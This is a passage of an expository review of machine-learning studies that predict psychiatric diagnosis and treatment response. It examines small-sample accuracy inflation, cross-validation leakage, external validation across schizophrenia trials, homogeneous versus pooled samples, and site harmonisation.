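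The researchers then imitated small studies by drawing random samples of 4 to 150 people, 1,000 at each size. They trained and tested a model within each sample by leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one person at a time for testing. In two further experiments, they kept either the test set or the training set large and varied the size of the other. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy they obtained.

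| People in the small set | Trained and tested within it | Trained on it, tested on 300 others | Trained on 1,254 others, tested on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10–95% | 32–69% | 35–95% |
| 100 | 35–81% | 51–70% | 51–79% |

With 300 test patients, no model exceeded 70% accuracy, however few people it had been trained on. The highest accuracies came from small test sets. A dummy model that guessed without using the scans showed the same kind of scatter around 50%, and so did 48 other versions of the analysis.

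Leave-one-out results also varied more than the formula implies. With 20 people, their standard deviation was 15 points, compared with about 11 from the formula. The formula treats the model as fixed, but in a small study the model also depends on who happened to take part.

Flint and colleagues drew their small samples at random from one pool, so the patients in them were about as mixed as in the whole pool, yet some samples still gave accuracies of 95%. Schnack and Kahn's explanation, that small studies do better because their patients are more alike, therefore isn't needed to account for the best small studies, though similarity between patients could still contribute.

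The findings above concern diagnosis. The largest collection of studies on treatment response is *Machine learning in the prediction of treatment response for emotional disorders* (Curtiss and DiPietro, 2025), which combined 155 studies of depression, anxiety and related conditions. The median sample was 175 patients and the average accuracy was 76%. A test for publication bias suggested that smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.49).

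Accuracy was also higher in studies where more patients responded, and lower where researchers had corrected for unequal numbers of responders and non-responders. Curtiss and DiPietro suspect that some models succeed mainly by predicting the more common outcome. Doing so can raise plain accuracy, which makes the 76% figure hard to interpret.

They also found higher accuracy in studies that used cross-validation than in those that split the data once into training and test sets, and attributed the difference to more robust methods. This is weak evidence that rigour raises accuracy, because only 16 of the studies used nested cross-validation, while 83 used ordinary cross-validation, which can allow the leaks described above.

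*Optimizing Treatment Strategies in the Bipolar Disorder Spectrum With Classical AI Approaches* (De Francesco, Archetti and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies, including ten of long-term response to mood-stabilising drugs. Among those ten, a study with 43 bipolar patients reached an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99, and one with 1,266 patients reached 0.61 to 0.71. These two studies differed in more than size, because the small one used cells grown from the patients and the large one used clinical data. Across all 35 studies, small samples often came with near-perfect AUCs, but a formal test for this asymmetry was not significant (p = 0.56).

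### Two designs, two results

Two careful studies of schizophrenia, each using a single dataset, had very different results. The first used data from RESIS, a German trial of repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head stimulates the brain with magnetic pulses. The trial enrolled patients at three hospitals who had marked negative symptoms, such as blunted emotion and social withdrawal.

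*Multimodal workflows optimally predict response to repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation* (Dong, Rokicki and colleagues, 2024) analysed 45 patients who received real stimulation and 47 who received a sham version. Response meant a fall of at least 20% in negative symptoms after three weeks. The predictors were 71,276 measurements from each brain scan, 25 clinical and social variables, and genetic scores, which were usable for only 30 of the 45 patients.

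The best model started with the brain scan and used further data only when the prediction was uncertain. In repeated nested cross-validation, it misclassified 3 of the 45 patients, for a balanced accuracy of 94% and an AUC of 0.99.

If the true accuracy were 70%, a result of 94% would be more than three standard errors too high, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. When the researchers shuffled the outcomes among patients 1,000 times, the shuffled data almost never produced comparable results. This is good evidence of some signal, but it doesn't show how large the signal is. The 94% also came from the best of seven possible sequences of steps, and two others scored 91% and 81%.

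Dong and colleagues then left out one hospital at a time. The balanced accuracy of the stepwise model fell from 94% to 70%, and that of the model with only clinical and social data fell from 65% to 48%. The researchers attribute the drop to smaller training sets, of 23 to 39 patients. When they shuffled patients between hospitals, the brain-scan and clinical models did about as badly as they had with the real hospitals, which supports this explanation. They didn't run this check on the stepwise model. Even if the explanation holds for that model too, its 94% accuracy depended heavily on having a few more patients to train on.

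The models did no better than chance in the sham group, which Dong and colleagues take as a sign that they predict the effect of real stimulation. But 47% of patients responded in each group, so the trial gave no evidence that real stimulation raised the response rate. Five of the six models also scored exactly 50.0% in the sham group, as a model would if it gave everyone the same prediction.

Dong and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they could not validate their models externally because no other multi-site randomised trial of this treatment existed. They offered the models to anyone who could test them, but no one appears to have done so. For a rough comparison, *Predictive modeling of response to repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation in treatment-resistant depression* (2025) describes a model based on the medical records of 232 patients in San Diego. Its AUC for response was 0.69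 in nested cross-validation. That model used no brain scans and was for a different illness.

The second study came from Copenhagen, where researchers designed their analysis to limit bias. Their 138 patients were in a first episode of schizophrenia and had never taken antipsychotics. The data covered cognitive tests, brain scans, electrical brain activity, symptoms and birth records.

The team chose its algorithms on 180 simulated datasets, built to resemble the real one in size and pattern of missing values. The main results on the real data came from the methods that had done best in these simulations, so the researchers did not try dozens of methods on the patients and keep whichever scored best by chance. They also ran a few weaker methods and settings on the real data to check the ranking from the simulations. They held out a random quarter of the patients 100 times, each time filling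 in missing values and tuning settings using only the training patients. They did all this twice, once with a single algorithm and once with a combination of several.

Neither version predicted treatment response. For the change in PANSS total over the first weeks or months of treatment, the errors were 96% and 104% as large as those from predicting the average for everyone. For poor response over an average of ten years, balanced accuracy was 50% in both versions. The same methods distinguished the patients from 151 healthy people with a balanced accuracy of 64%, so they could detect a signal of moderate size.

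The negative result has its own weaknesses. The researchers pooled three cohorts that differed in drug, scanner and length of treatment, which ranged from six weeks to six months. Only 25 patients counted as poor long-term responders, which leaves about six in each test set. The researchers also calculated the percentage change in PANSS without first subtracting the scale's minimum score of 30. The study could therefore have missed a modest signal. It had no independent sample, and it produced no working model to test in one.

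The two studies differ in treatment, outcome and patients, so their results don't contradict each other. Nested cross-validation can't explain the difference in results, since both studies used it.

### What reviews of the field have found

Reviewers use a standard checklist to grade a study's "risk of bias", the risk that flaws in its design or analysis have distorted the reported performance. In a July 2026 review, De Francesco and colleagues rated the great majority of their 35 studies as high risk, mainly because of small samples, poor handling of overfitting and a lack of external validation. Meehan and colleagues had earlier rated 94.5% of their 308 models as high risk. The most common fault was too few patients with the outcome for the number of candidate predictors. The median was about four such patients per predictor, while the usual minimum is 10 and a more recent recommendation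 is 20.

Two other reviews counted external tests. *Machine learning approaches in the therapeutic outcome prediction in major depressive disorder* (Ntam, Huebner and colleagues, 2025) covered depression, and *Implementing Precision Psychiatry* (2020) covered psychiatry as a whole.

| Review | What it counted | Tested on independent patients |
|---|---|---|
| De Francesco and colleagues, 2026 | 35 studies of bipolar treatment | 2 (6%) |
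| Ntam and colleagues, 2025 | 29 studies of depression treatment | 6 (21%) |
| Meehan and colleagues, 2022 | 308 psychiatric models | 62 (20%) |
| *Implementing Precision Psychiatry*, 2020 | 584 psychiatric studies | 27 (5%) |

The percentages don't form a trend, because the reviews had different inclusion criteria. For example, Meehan and colleagues left out models based mainly on scans or genes. External testing is also rarer for treatment response than the table suggests. Both of the externally tested bipolar studies predicted outcomes such as relapse and death, and none of the 18 that predicted treatment response had been tested on a separate cohort.

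An external test also does not guarantee quality. Ntam and colleagues count five of their six external tests as successful, but one of the five models had an accuracy of only 51% in one of the three treatment groups it was tested on. In *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes*, Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues (2024) found 28 studies with external tests in mood, anxiety and psychotic disorders. Only two raised little concern about either bias or relevance to ordinary patients. In 12 of the 28, the main worry about relevance was strict entry criteria.

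The average discrimination in that review, mostly measured as AUC, was 0.72. The prediction interval, the range in which the result of a further study would be expected to fall, ran from 0.46 to 0.89. These figures may be too high, because the reviewers took the best model for each outcome when a study reported several.

Meehan and colleagues could compare the AUC in the development data with the AUC in independent patients for 49 models. The AUC was lower in the independent patients for 38 of them. Of the other 11 models, only four had been tested on a sample with more than 100 patients who had the outcome.

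Some of those losses reflect leakage and overfitting, which proper nesting would have exposed. But even flawless cross-validation only estimates how well a model will perform on further patients from the same clinics, with the same entry criteria, treatments and raters. Every fold shares these features, so cross-validation can't distinguish a predictor that works only in that setting from one that works everywhere. Leaving out whole hospitals, as Dong and colleagues did, is a harder test, but the three hospitals in RESIS all followed the same trial protocol.

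## Tests between clinical trials: antipsychotic treatment

When researchers train a model in one clinical trial and test it in another, the hospitals, raters and entry criteria all change at once. Chekroud and colleagues ran such a test on five schizophrenia trials, with 1,513 patients and 217 predictors. One company, Janssen, funded all five, and the researchers chose them because they were so comparable. The researchers registered their plan in 2016, before they had access to the data.

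### Five trials, four tests

The researchers fitted elastic net models to predict remission after four weeks and measured balanced accuracy in four ways. The last column shows how many results beat chance after correction for 35 comparisons.

| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same patients for training and testing | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within one trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
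| Training on one trial, testing on another | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Training on four trials, testing on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The abstract contrasts "high accuracy" within a trial with chance performance outside it. The high accuracy is the 0.72 in the first row, which comes from testing each model on the patients used to train it. Cross-validation within the same trial lowers accuracy by 12 points, and testing on other trials lowers it by only six more, to 0.54.

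Even those six may be an overestimate. The researchers did not nest their cross-validation, so 0.60 is probably a little too high.

The results in other trials were poor but not always at chance. The average was 54% and the best pair reached 61%, so PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024) was wrong to report that the models "failed to break 50%" in other trials. Chekroud and colleagues found the same general pattern with their three other outcomes. They also found it with a random forest, an algorithm that combines many decision trees and can detect interactions between predictors, which overfitted its training patients even more.

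### Three explanations for the poor results

Chekroud and colleagues suggest three possible explanations, and their results are relevant to each. The patients may have differed too much between trials, the trials may not have collected the right data, or outcomes may depend too much on context.

If differences between patients were the problem, models should transfer best between the most similar trials, and at first sight they did. The three trials of adults of mixed ages make six pairs, counting each direction separately. Models beat chance in three of these pairs, but in none of the 14 pairs that involved teenagers or older adults.

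However, the pattern did not hold consistently for the other outcomes, and these three trials were also the largest. In the smallest trial, which enrolled older adults, only 24 of the 99 patients remitted, so the standard error of a balanced accuracy is about 6 percentage points, compared with about 2.5 in the largest trial. A model with the same balanced accuracy of 60% in both trials would therefore be significantly better than chance only in the largest.

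Chekroud and colleagues mislabel one of the three trials as "adults first episode". The study number they give belongs to a trial of hospital patients whose existing schizophrenia had recently worsened. Its report, *Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Study of Paliperidone Extended-Release and Quetiapine in Inpatients* (2009), describes patients aged 18 to 65 who were at least "markedly ill" and had symptoms such as hostility and poor impulse control. NEJM Clinician reports that they had been ill for ten years on average. The trial's 82.2% response rate and average starting PANSS total of 103.0 therefore come from severely ill adults with long histories of schizophrenia.

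This weakens the first explanation. The three adult trials were more alike in illness stage than their labels suggest, and prediction still failed for half of the pairs among them.

The second explanation, missing data, fits the low accuracy within trials. The models had no information about patients' social circumstances, which had predicted outcomes in earlier research on first-episode psychosis. In two of the five trials, even the cross-validated models did no better than chance. But a lack of informative predictors should limit accuracy as much in the trial a model was trained on as in other trials. It can't explain the further drop from 0.60 to 0.54 unless the missing factors also varied from trial to trial.

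The third explanation is that a model trained on one trial can't learn how features shared by everyone in it, such as the treatment protocol, affect the outcome. Chekroud and colleagues note that large companies ran the trials to similar standards, which should have kept differences in these features between trials small. In the mislabelled trial, however, doctors could add other psychiatric drugs, including other antipsychotics, after two weeks. In the second phase, 53% of patients on paliperidone, 55% on quetiapine and 67% on placebo received at least one added drug.

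By week four, many placebo patients in this trial were also taking an active drug. The models included terms that let each predictor's effect differ between drug and placebo, and there is little reason to expect those terms to hold in a trial where placebo patients receive nothing else. Still, at least one of the three successful pairs must have involved this trial, because the other two adult trials form only two pairs with each other.

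The treatments offered in a trial also affect which patients stay in it. Nearly a quarter of the patients enrolled in the five trials had no usable four-week data. In the mislabelled trial, 12.5% of placebo patients dropped out within six weeks because their treatment wasn't working, compared with 1.9% of those on paliperidone. A model trained on the remaining patients predicts remission among people who stay in a trial.

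Training on four trials at once did not help with differences in context. This is weak evidence about whether combining trials can help, because four trials provide only four examples of any feature that is constant within a trial.

### Overfitting as a fourth explanation

Chekroud and colleagues name overfitting as a risk at the start of their paper but leave it out of their three explanations, though it fits the results well. The usual minimum is 10 remissions per predictor. The trial of older adults had 24 remissions for 217 predictors, and even the trial with the most remissions had 153, fewer than one per predictor. The elastic net's penalties reduce overfitting but don't eliminate it. Chekroud told PsychiatryOnline that such programs were "just 'learning' certain idiosyncrasies within their small dataset".

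*Why Validation Matters* (Chekroud, 2018), an earlier analysis of five antipsychotic trials, used 125 predictors to predict a 25% fall in PANSS scores. The models' balanced accuracy was 75% to 100% on the patients they were trained on, 48% to 61% when they were trained on a random half of a trial and tested on the other half, and 49% to 59% on trials left out of the training data.

Models trained on one half of a trial and tested on the other did about as badly as models tested on a different trial, even though patients in the two halves shared the same protocol, entry criteria and hospitals. Halving a small trial makes overfitting worse, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the models clearly performed poorly even without differences between trials.

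In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) tested this idea. They used four- or five-week outcomes for 4,634 patients from 18 placebo-controlled trials of risperidone and paliperidone, including the five trials that Chekroud and colleagues had used. They pooled the patients and randomly drew training and test sets of the same sizes as Chekroud and colleagues had used. This removed any systematic difference between training and test patients.

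They then trained models on 33 predictors: the 30 PANSS items, age, sex, and whether the patient received a drug or placebo. Next they added random noise variables until they had as many predictors as Chekroud and colleagues had used.

| Algorithm | 33 predictors | With noise variables added |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 0.58 | 0.54 (217 predictors) |
| Random forest | 0.61 | 0.53 (137 predictors) |

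Adding noise reproduced the 0.54 without any differences between trials. This shows that too many predictors could have caused the result, but not that they did. The other 184 predictors in the original study were blood tests, rating scales and interaction terms, some of which may have carried information. The original elastic net results for the five left-out trials were also compatible with the model both with and without noise, because estimates from single trials are so imprecise.

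In a further experiment, Hieronymus and colleagues combined five algorithms and used only the 33 predictors. Balanced accuracy was 0.60 with 384 training patients and 0.63 with 4,384. In three trials they had not yet used in the analysis, it was 0.68 with the larger training set. These trials had no placebo group and fewer dropouts, which may have made their patients' responses easier to predict.

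The researchers also left out each of the 18 trials in turn. For 16 of them, accuracy was within the 95% range expected for a random group of patients of the same size. About one of the 18 should fall outside that range by chance, and two did. Differences between the trials therefore seem to have had little effect on accuracy, although all the trials tested closely related drugs (paliperidone is derived from risperidone) and came from the same company's research programme.

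Simulations suggest why adding training patients improved predictions only slowly. Hieronymus and colleagues simulated 50 weak predictors, each correlated at 0.05 with the outcome, and mixed them with 450 useless ones. An elastic net trained on 1,600 patients reached only 41% of the best possible performance, compared with 93% when the correlations were 0.15. They argue that any strong, simple predictors in routine trial data would have been found by now, so the remaining ones are probably weak or complex, and finding them will take either far more patients or a better choice of variables.

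### Two populations in which remission carried over

Coutts and colleagues got better results than Chekroud and colleagues, even though their two populations differed more than Chekroud and colleagues' trials did. They trained one set of models on 594 Americans with established schizophrenia and another on 323 Europeans in a first episode of psychosis, then tested each set on the other group. Remission at three months was more than twice as common in the first-episode group.

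The models used 91 predictors available in both datasets, including individual symptoms, depression, employment, physical measurements, the drug prescribed and two short cognitive tests. The algorithm was a linear support vector machine, which, like logistic regression, gives each predictor a weight. The researchers used repeated nested cross-validation and did all data preparation inside the training folds.

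For outcomes on a continuous scale, the measure of accuracy was the correlation (r) between predicted and observed values, which is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one. Each row of the table shows how well the two models predicted the same patients.

| Outcome at three months | Patients tested | Model from their own group, cross-validated | Model from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
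| Remission (balanced accuracy) | Established | 69.0% | 65.7% |
| | First episode | 62.4% | 63.5% |
| Final PANSS total (r) | Established | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| | First episode | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Percentage change in PANSS (r) | Established | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| | First episode | 0.23 | 0.20 |

For remission, performance was 3.3 points lower with the other group's model in one population and no lower in the other. Both transferred models were clearly better than chance. Given the number of patients, the standard errors of their scores are roughly 2 and 3 points, so the results don't show whether transfer caused any real loss.

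The table also shows that performance depended more on the test patients than on the training patients. Both models predicted final severity better in established schizophrenia than in the first-episode group. This is why the first-episode model appears to improve, from 0.44 to 0.58, when tested on new patients.

The abstract gives the external correlations for final severity as 0.4 to 0.5, but the results section gives 0.40 and 0.58. The results section is probably right, because its figures are more precise and each refers to a specific test. The upper figure in the abstract is probably a rounding or editing error. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for 34% of the variation in final scores, while a correlation of 0.5 would account for 25%.

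Coutts and colleagues also tried to predict a symptom reduction of at least 25%. Their models predicted poorly in the groups they were trained on and failed in the other group. Chekroud and colleagues' models also failed in new groups.

The reported accuracy held up in some further tests. The remission model was 72.6% accurate in 83 patients from seven American hospitals that had supplied no training data. A simplified version with no more than ten predictors was 65.3% accurate in another 284 patients from the American trial. At 12 months, the established-schizophrenia model was 66.3% accurate, but the first-episode model was only 57.1% accurate. Post-traumatic stress disorder was among the most important predictors of final severity in the first-episode group, although only one of the 323 patients had it, a result the researchers call statistical noise.

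#### Calibration

The predicted probabilities were less reliable than the rankings. Coutts and colleagues sorted patients into ten bands by their predicted risk of not remitting and averaged the gap between predicted and observed frequencies. By convention, an average gap of 0.10 or less is good. The established-schizophrenia model had an average gap of 0.16 in its own group and 0.23 in the first-episode group. The first-episode model had an average gap of 0.18 in both groups.

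The established-schizophrenia model overestimated the risk of non-remission in first-episode patients, and the first-episode model underestimated it in established schizophrenia, as expected from the difference in base rates. More surprisingly, each model also made the opposite error in its own group. The established-schizophrenia model underestimated the risk in a group where most patients did not remit, and the first-episode model overestimated it in a group where most did. This would happen if the algorithm treated the two outcomes as equally common. Coutts and colleagues say that the models may need recalibration for each setting. They don't consider them ready for clinical use, partly because the first-episode model had a positive net benefit (a measure of whether acting on predictions does more good than harm) in only a narrow range of situations.

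#### Subgroups

In established schizophrenia, the balanced accuracy for predicting remission was 71.0% in men and 63.3% in women. In the first-episode group, it was 66.1% and 61.8%. Coutts and colleagues report very small p-values for these differences, but they calculated them across 100 cross-validation folds that reuse the same patients, which exaggerates the strength of the evidence. The 7.7-point difference in established schizophrenia has a standard error of about 5 points based on the number of patients, so it could be due to chance. Coutts and colleagues also write that the established-schizophrenia model predicted final severity better in men, but the two correlations are reversed in their table.

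Among patients with established schizophrenia, accuracy was 69.5% in White patients and 66.7% in others. The first-episode group had too few patients of other races for this comparison. Accuracy varied more between drugs. In the first-episode group, it ranged from 53.5% for quetiapine to 75.0% for haloperidol, but each of these subgroups had fewer than 70 patients.

### Why final severity is easier to predict than change

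A patient who starts with severe symptoms will usually still have more symptoms after three months than one who starts with mild symptoms, even if both improve by the same proportion. Suppose two patients start at 110 and 60 points on the PANSS, which has a minimum score of 30. If each loses 40% of their points above the minimum, they finish at 78 and 48. Their starting scores alone would be enough to predict which patient would end up more ill, but not which would improve by a larger proportion.

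The size of this effect can be estimated. Let x be a patient's starting score minus 30, and q the share of those points that remains at three months. The final score is then 30 + qx, and the percentage improvement is 100(1 − q). Suppose that q has nothing to do with the starting score or any other predictor, so that no model could predict improvement at all. The starting score would still correlate with the final score:

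r = μ_q σ_x / √(μ_q² σ_x² + σ_q² (μ_x² + σ_x²))

Here μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. In the established-schizophrenia group, x had a mean of 45.7 (σ = 17.8) and q had a mean of 0.864 (σ = 0.426), which gives r = 0.59. In the first-episode group, x had a mean of 58.9 (σ = 20.0) and q had a mean of 0.466 (σ = 0.272), which gives r = 0.48.

The machine-learning models reached correlations of 0.58 to 0.68 in the first group and 0.40 to 0.44 in the second, so a model with no ability to predict improvement could have done about as well. The calculation is rough because it overstates how much final scores varied. Using their real spread would make the calculated correlations even higher. The calculation also explains why final severity was easier to predict in established schizophrenia, where patients kept on average 86% of their symptom points, than in a first episode, where they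 kept 47%.

The correlations with percentage change, 0.14 to 0.23, are therefore a better guide to how well the models predicted improvement. Squaring them shows that the predictions accounted for 2% to 5% of the variation in percentage change.

Remission has the same weakness, because patients who start close to the threshold need little improvement to cross it. Hieronymus and colleagues warn that their own models may rely on this.

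Coutts and colleagues also checked whether the model relied only on initial severity, by dividing patients into four equal groups from mildest to most severe. In established schizophrenia, balanced accuracy for remission was 60% to 62% in the two middle groups and 50% to 57% in the mildest and most severe groups. They argue that a model relying only on initial severity would do best at the extremes, so this one must also use other information.

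That argument does not hold for balanced accuracy, because a model that predicts remission for everyone in the mildest group scores only 50% there, however many of them remit. A model that relied mostly on initial severity would therefore do worst in the mildest and most severe groups, as this one did. Accuracy within every group was also well below the 69% for all patients together, which suggests that much of the overall accuracy came from differences in initial severity. The first-episode model did best in the first and third groups (67% to 69%), which fits neither explanation, but each group had only about 80 patients.

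Coutts and colleagues also found that, in established schizophrenia, their models predicted final severity best when symptoms changed little. The correlation was 0.65 among patients whose symptoms changed by less than 20%, 0.42 among those who improved more and 0.13 among those who got worse. (The group sizes make clear that the paper's table swaps the headings for improvement and worsening.) Accuracy for remission varied less across these groups, at 74%, 71% and 67%. They accept that the persistence of symptoms explains part of their results, especially for final severity.

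### Why the studies disagree about remission

Chekroud and colleagues did not try to predict the final PANSS total, so their results can't be compared with the other study's highest correlations, which were for that outcome. The two studies' results broadly agree on change in symptoms and disagree only on remission, which both defined in the same way. The third study helps narrow down the reasons for this disagreement.

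| | Chekroud and colleagues | Hieronymus and colleagues | Coutts and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training patients | 99–481 from one trial, 1,032–1,414 from four | 384–4,384 | 323 or 594 |
| Predictors | 217 | 33 | 91 |
| Time of outcome | 4 weeks | 4 weeks (5 in some trials) | 3 months |
| Placebo patients in training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Balanced accuracy in unseen trials | 54% on average | 63–68% | 64–66% |

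Differences between patients can't explain the gap, because Coutts and colleagues' remission models transferred between two groups that differed in age, continent and illness stage. A larger training set can't explain it either. Coutts and colleagues trained their models on 323 or 594 patients, while the models that Chekroud and colleagues trained on four trials used more than 1,000.

The number of predictors is a more likely cause, but the two studies had similar ratios of outcomes to predictors. With four trials combined, Chekroud and colleagues had 1.7 to 2.3 remissions per predictor. Coutts and colleagues had 1.1 to 2.0 cases of the less common outcome per predictor. The choice of predictors may therefore matter more than the number. Coutts and colleagues had cognitive tests and employment status, which both contributed to their remission models, while Chekroud and colleagues had laboratory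 tests and many interaction terms.

The longer follow-up may have helped, but it wasn't essential, since Hieronymus and colleagues measured outcomes mostly at four weeks and still reached 63% to 68%. They also used no cognitive tests and included placebo patients in the training data, so neither of those differences can be decisive alone.

The studies also differed in how much patients' initial severity varied. The standard deviation of the starting PANSS total was 13.2 points in Chekroud and colleagues' five trials combined, and 17.8 and 20.0 in the two groups that Coutts and colleagues studied. If severity were the only predictor, with the same weight everywhere, narrowing the spread from 17.8 to 13.2 points would reduce a balanced accuracy of 65% to about 61%, and narrowing it from 20.0 points would reduce it to about 60%. This could account for four or five percentage points of the gap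 in accuracy, which is about ten.

Researchers can't use the existing results to separate the effects of this wider spread from the effects of the longer follow-up, different predictors and different algorithm, because all four changed together. They could separate some of these effects by fitting models to both collections of trials with the same algorithm, the same few predictors and an outcome in the same week, and reporting the accuracy among patients who started out equally ill.

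## Direct comparisons of homogeneous and heterogeneous samples

Restricting a sample to similar patients makes it more likely that a predictor works the same way in all of them. But it leaves fewer patients to learn from, and the model applies to fewer people. A fair test of whether the restriction helps would train models on equal numbers of similar and mixed patients from the same clinics, then have them predict the same outcome in the same test patients. The available comparisons each meet only some of these conditions.

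### One diagnosis or many

*Predicting cognitive behavioral therapy outcome in the outpatient sector* (Hilbert, Kunas and colleagues, 2020) used the routine records of 2,147 patients at a university outpatient centre. The patients had a broad range of diagnoses, and all received cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking therapy that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. The predictors were demographic details, symptom scores and ratings of how much the illness impaired daily life, all recorded before treatment.

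The researchers compared several algorithms and tested the best ones on patients not used in training. Balanced accuracy for remission was 59%. Predicted and actual symptom change correlated at 0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. Neither restricting the sample to more homogeneous subgroups nor using more sophisticated methods improved predictions considerably.

The group then studied patients with a single diagnosis in *Identifying CBT non-response among OCD outpatients* (Hilbert, Jacobi and colleagues, 2021). All 533 patients had obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and attended a specialised clinic. The study again used routine data and tested predictions on unseen patients. Balanced accuracy for remission was 65%, and the correlation for symptom change was 0.31.

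Both figures are higher than in the mixed sample, but Hilbert and colleagues concluded that predictions in a homogeneous sample "are not per se superior". The difference between the correlations would be less than one standard error even if every patient in both studies had been used for testing. For remission, the uncertainty depends on how many patients the researchers kept for testing. If they kept a quarter of each sample, the standard errors would be about 2 and 4 percentage points, and the six-point gap could easily be due to chance.

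The two studies differed in more than diagnosis. The OCD study had only a quarter as many patients, which should have made its model worse, so the comparison may understate the benefit of similarity. On the other hand, the OCD study could ask better questions, which is a separate advantage from having similar patients. For example, its predictors could include the age at which OCD symptoms began, which has no meaning in a mixed sample. Patients whose symptoms began later were more likely to remit.

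The subgroup analysis in the first study avoids some of these problems because the clinic and the methods stayed the same. But each subgroup was smaller than the full sample, so the disadvantage of having fewer patients could have cancelled out any benefit from the patients being more similar.

Zantvoort, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset size versus homogeneity*, studied dataset size and patient similarity together. Their 6,418 patients had received internet-based CBT from a Stockholm clinic that runs separate 12-week programmes for depression, social anxiety and panic disorder. The predictors included symptom scores and online activity from the first four weeks of treatment. The outcome was dropout, so the results don't show how well models can predict treatment response, but the design suits the question better than Hilbert and colleagues' did.

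The researchers trained some models on patients with one disorder and others on patients with all three, using small, medium and large training sets. They tested every model on the same fifth of the patients. Pooling the disorders improved the predictions in eight of nine settings. The table gives the results for test patients with depression. "Natural mix" means that each disorder kept its usual share of the patients, and "equal shares" means that each made up a third.

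| Trained on depression only | Balanced accuracy | Trained on all three disorders | Balanced accuracy, natural mix | Balanced accuracy, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 patients | 64% | 294 patients | 66% | 62% |
| 291 patients | about 64% | 873 patients | 67% | 67% |
| 2,304 patients | about 64% | 5,132 or 3,912 patients | 69% | 68% |

(The two approximate figures are the pooled results minus the gains that Zantvoort and colleagues report.)

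The comparison closest to equal size is between 291 patients with depression and 294 with mixed disorders. The first group gave 64% and the second 66% or 62%, so having similar patients made no clear difference. Adding more patients with depression didn't help. A model trained on 873 patients with mixed disorders did better than one trained on 2,304 patients with depression.

Zantvoort and colleagues suggest that mixed data make a model learn general patterns instead of ones specific to a single programme. This is plausible, but the advantage of pooling is only about 3 points, and each result has a standard error of about 2 points. With medium-sized training sets, however, predictions for patients with panic disorder were 4 points better when the model was trained only on that group. With large training sets, pooling made almost no difference for panic disorder or social anxiety.

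The clinic would have made the wrong choice if it had relied on cross-validation. Within the training data, the single-disorder models had higher median scores than both pooled versions in six of the nine settings. The model trained on the smallest social anxiety dataset had the highest cross-validated accuracy of all, but it did worse on the test patients than any other social anxiety model, scoring 14 points below its cross-validated result. Part of the problem is that cross-validation tests a single-disorder model only on that disorder and a pooled model on all three, so the scores come from different groups of patients.

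The three programmes in Stockholm shared a platform, structure, referral process and staff. Pooling their data mixes diagnoses but leaves almost everything else uniform, so the results may not apply to pooling data from different hospitals.

### Narrower subsets of a study with six sites

In *Predicting Antidepressant Treatment Response From Cortical Structure on MRI*, Poirot, Boucherie and colleagues (2025) used the thickness and surface area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to try to predict who would respond to an antidepressant. Their data covered 262 patients with depression from six cohorts in ENIGMA, an international consortium that pools brain scans from existing studies. They defined response as a fall of at least 50% in symptom scores after 4 to 12 weeks, and registered the main analysis before receiving the data.

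Balanced accuracy was 50.5%, no better than chance. It stayed at chance with each of three algorithms and four ways of presenting the scans, and adding clinical data such as age and initial severity didn't help. Leaving out one site at a time gave 52.3%.

The cohorts differed widely in average age (15 to 51 years), average length of treatment (4 to 12 weeks) and response rate (38% to 84%). To see whether these differences were hiding a signal, Poirot and colleagues repeated the analysis in three subsets.

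| Patients | Number | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All six cohorts | 262 | 50.5% |
| Largest cohort only (Hiroshima) | 92 | 49.6% |
| Three cohorts with response rates below 50% | 157 | 50.1% |
| The quarter who improved least and the quarter who improved most | 132 | 63.9% |

Accuracy stayed at chance even within a single hospital, where scanner, country and study design did not differ. Poirot and colleagues take this as a sign that differences between sites are not the main obstacle. With 92 patients, however, the standard error is about 5 points, so the true accuracy within that hospital could still be nearly 60%.

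Predictions beat chance only in the last subset (p = 0.001), which the researchers selected by how much patients had improved. No clinic could use this result, because a doctor can't know in advance whether a new patient will end up in one of the extreme quarters, where the 63.9% applies, or in the middle half.

Removing the middle half of patients also makes any weak signal look stronger. Suppose a model's score correlates at 0.2 with improvement and both follow normal curves. If all patients are split at the median into better and worse halves, the score puts 1/2 + arcsin(0.2)/π = 56% of them in the correct half. If the same score is tested only on the quarters that improved most and least, it is right 60% of the time, because the patients who were hardest to classify have been removed.

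This effect is too small to explain a 13-point difference on its own. Chance may have contributed, since the standard errors are about 3 points for the full sample and 4 for the extreme quarters. The models may also have learned more from the extreme patients because most patients near the 50% cutoff, which separates people with nearly identical outcomes, were missing. Poirot and colleagues suggest that the two extremes may contain biologically distinct subgroups, but they advise caution because the subset is so unlike a clinical population.

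If training on patients with extreme outcomes produces a better model, researchers could use it for everyone. They would have to show that it is better by testing it on all new patients, including those who turn out to improve moderately.

### Can statistics make sites comparable?

Researchers can try to correct for differences between sites instead of leaving sites out. This is called harmonisation. For example, two scanners may give different values for the same brain. The simplest correction subtracts each site's average from its patients' values. This removes a constant shift between sites, but not any difference in how spread out their values are.

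ComBat, the method that Poirot and colleagues used, corrects both. For each measurement, it estimates what would be expected from characteristics such as age and sex, how far the site's values are shifted (γ), and how much wider or narrower their spread is (δ). The corrected value is

corrected = expected + (measured − expected − γ) / δ

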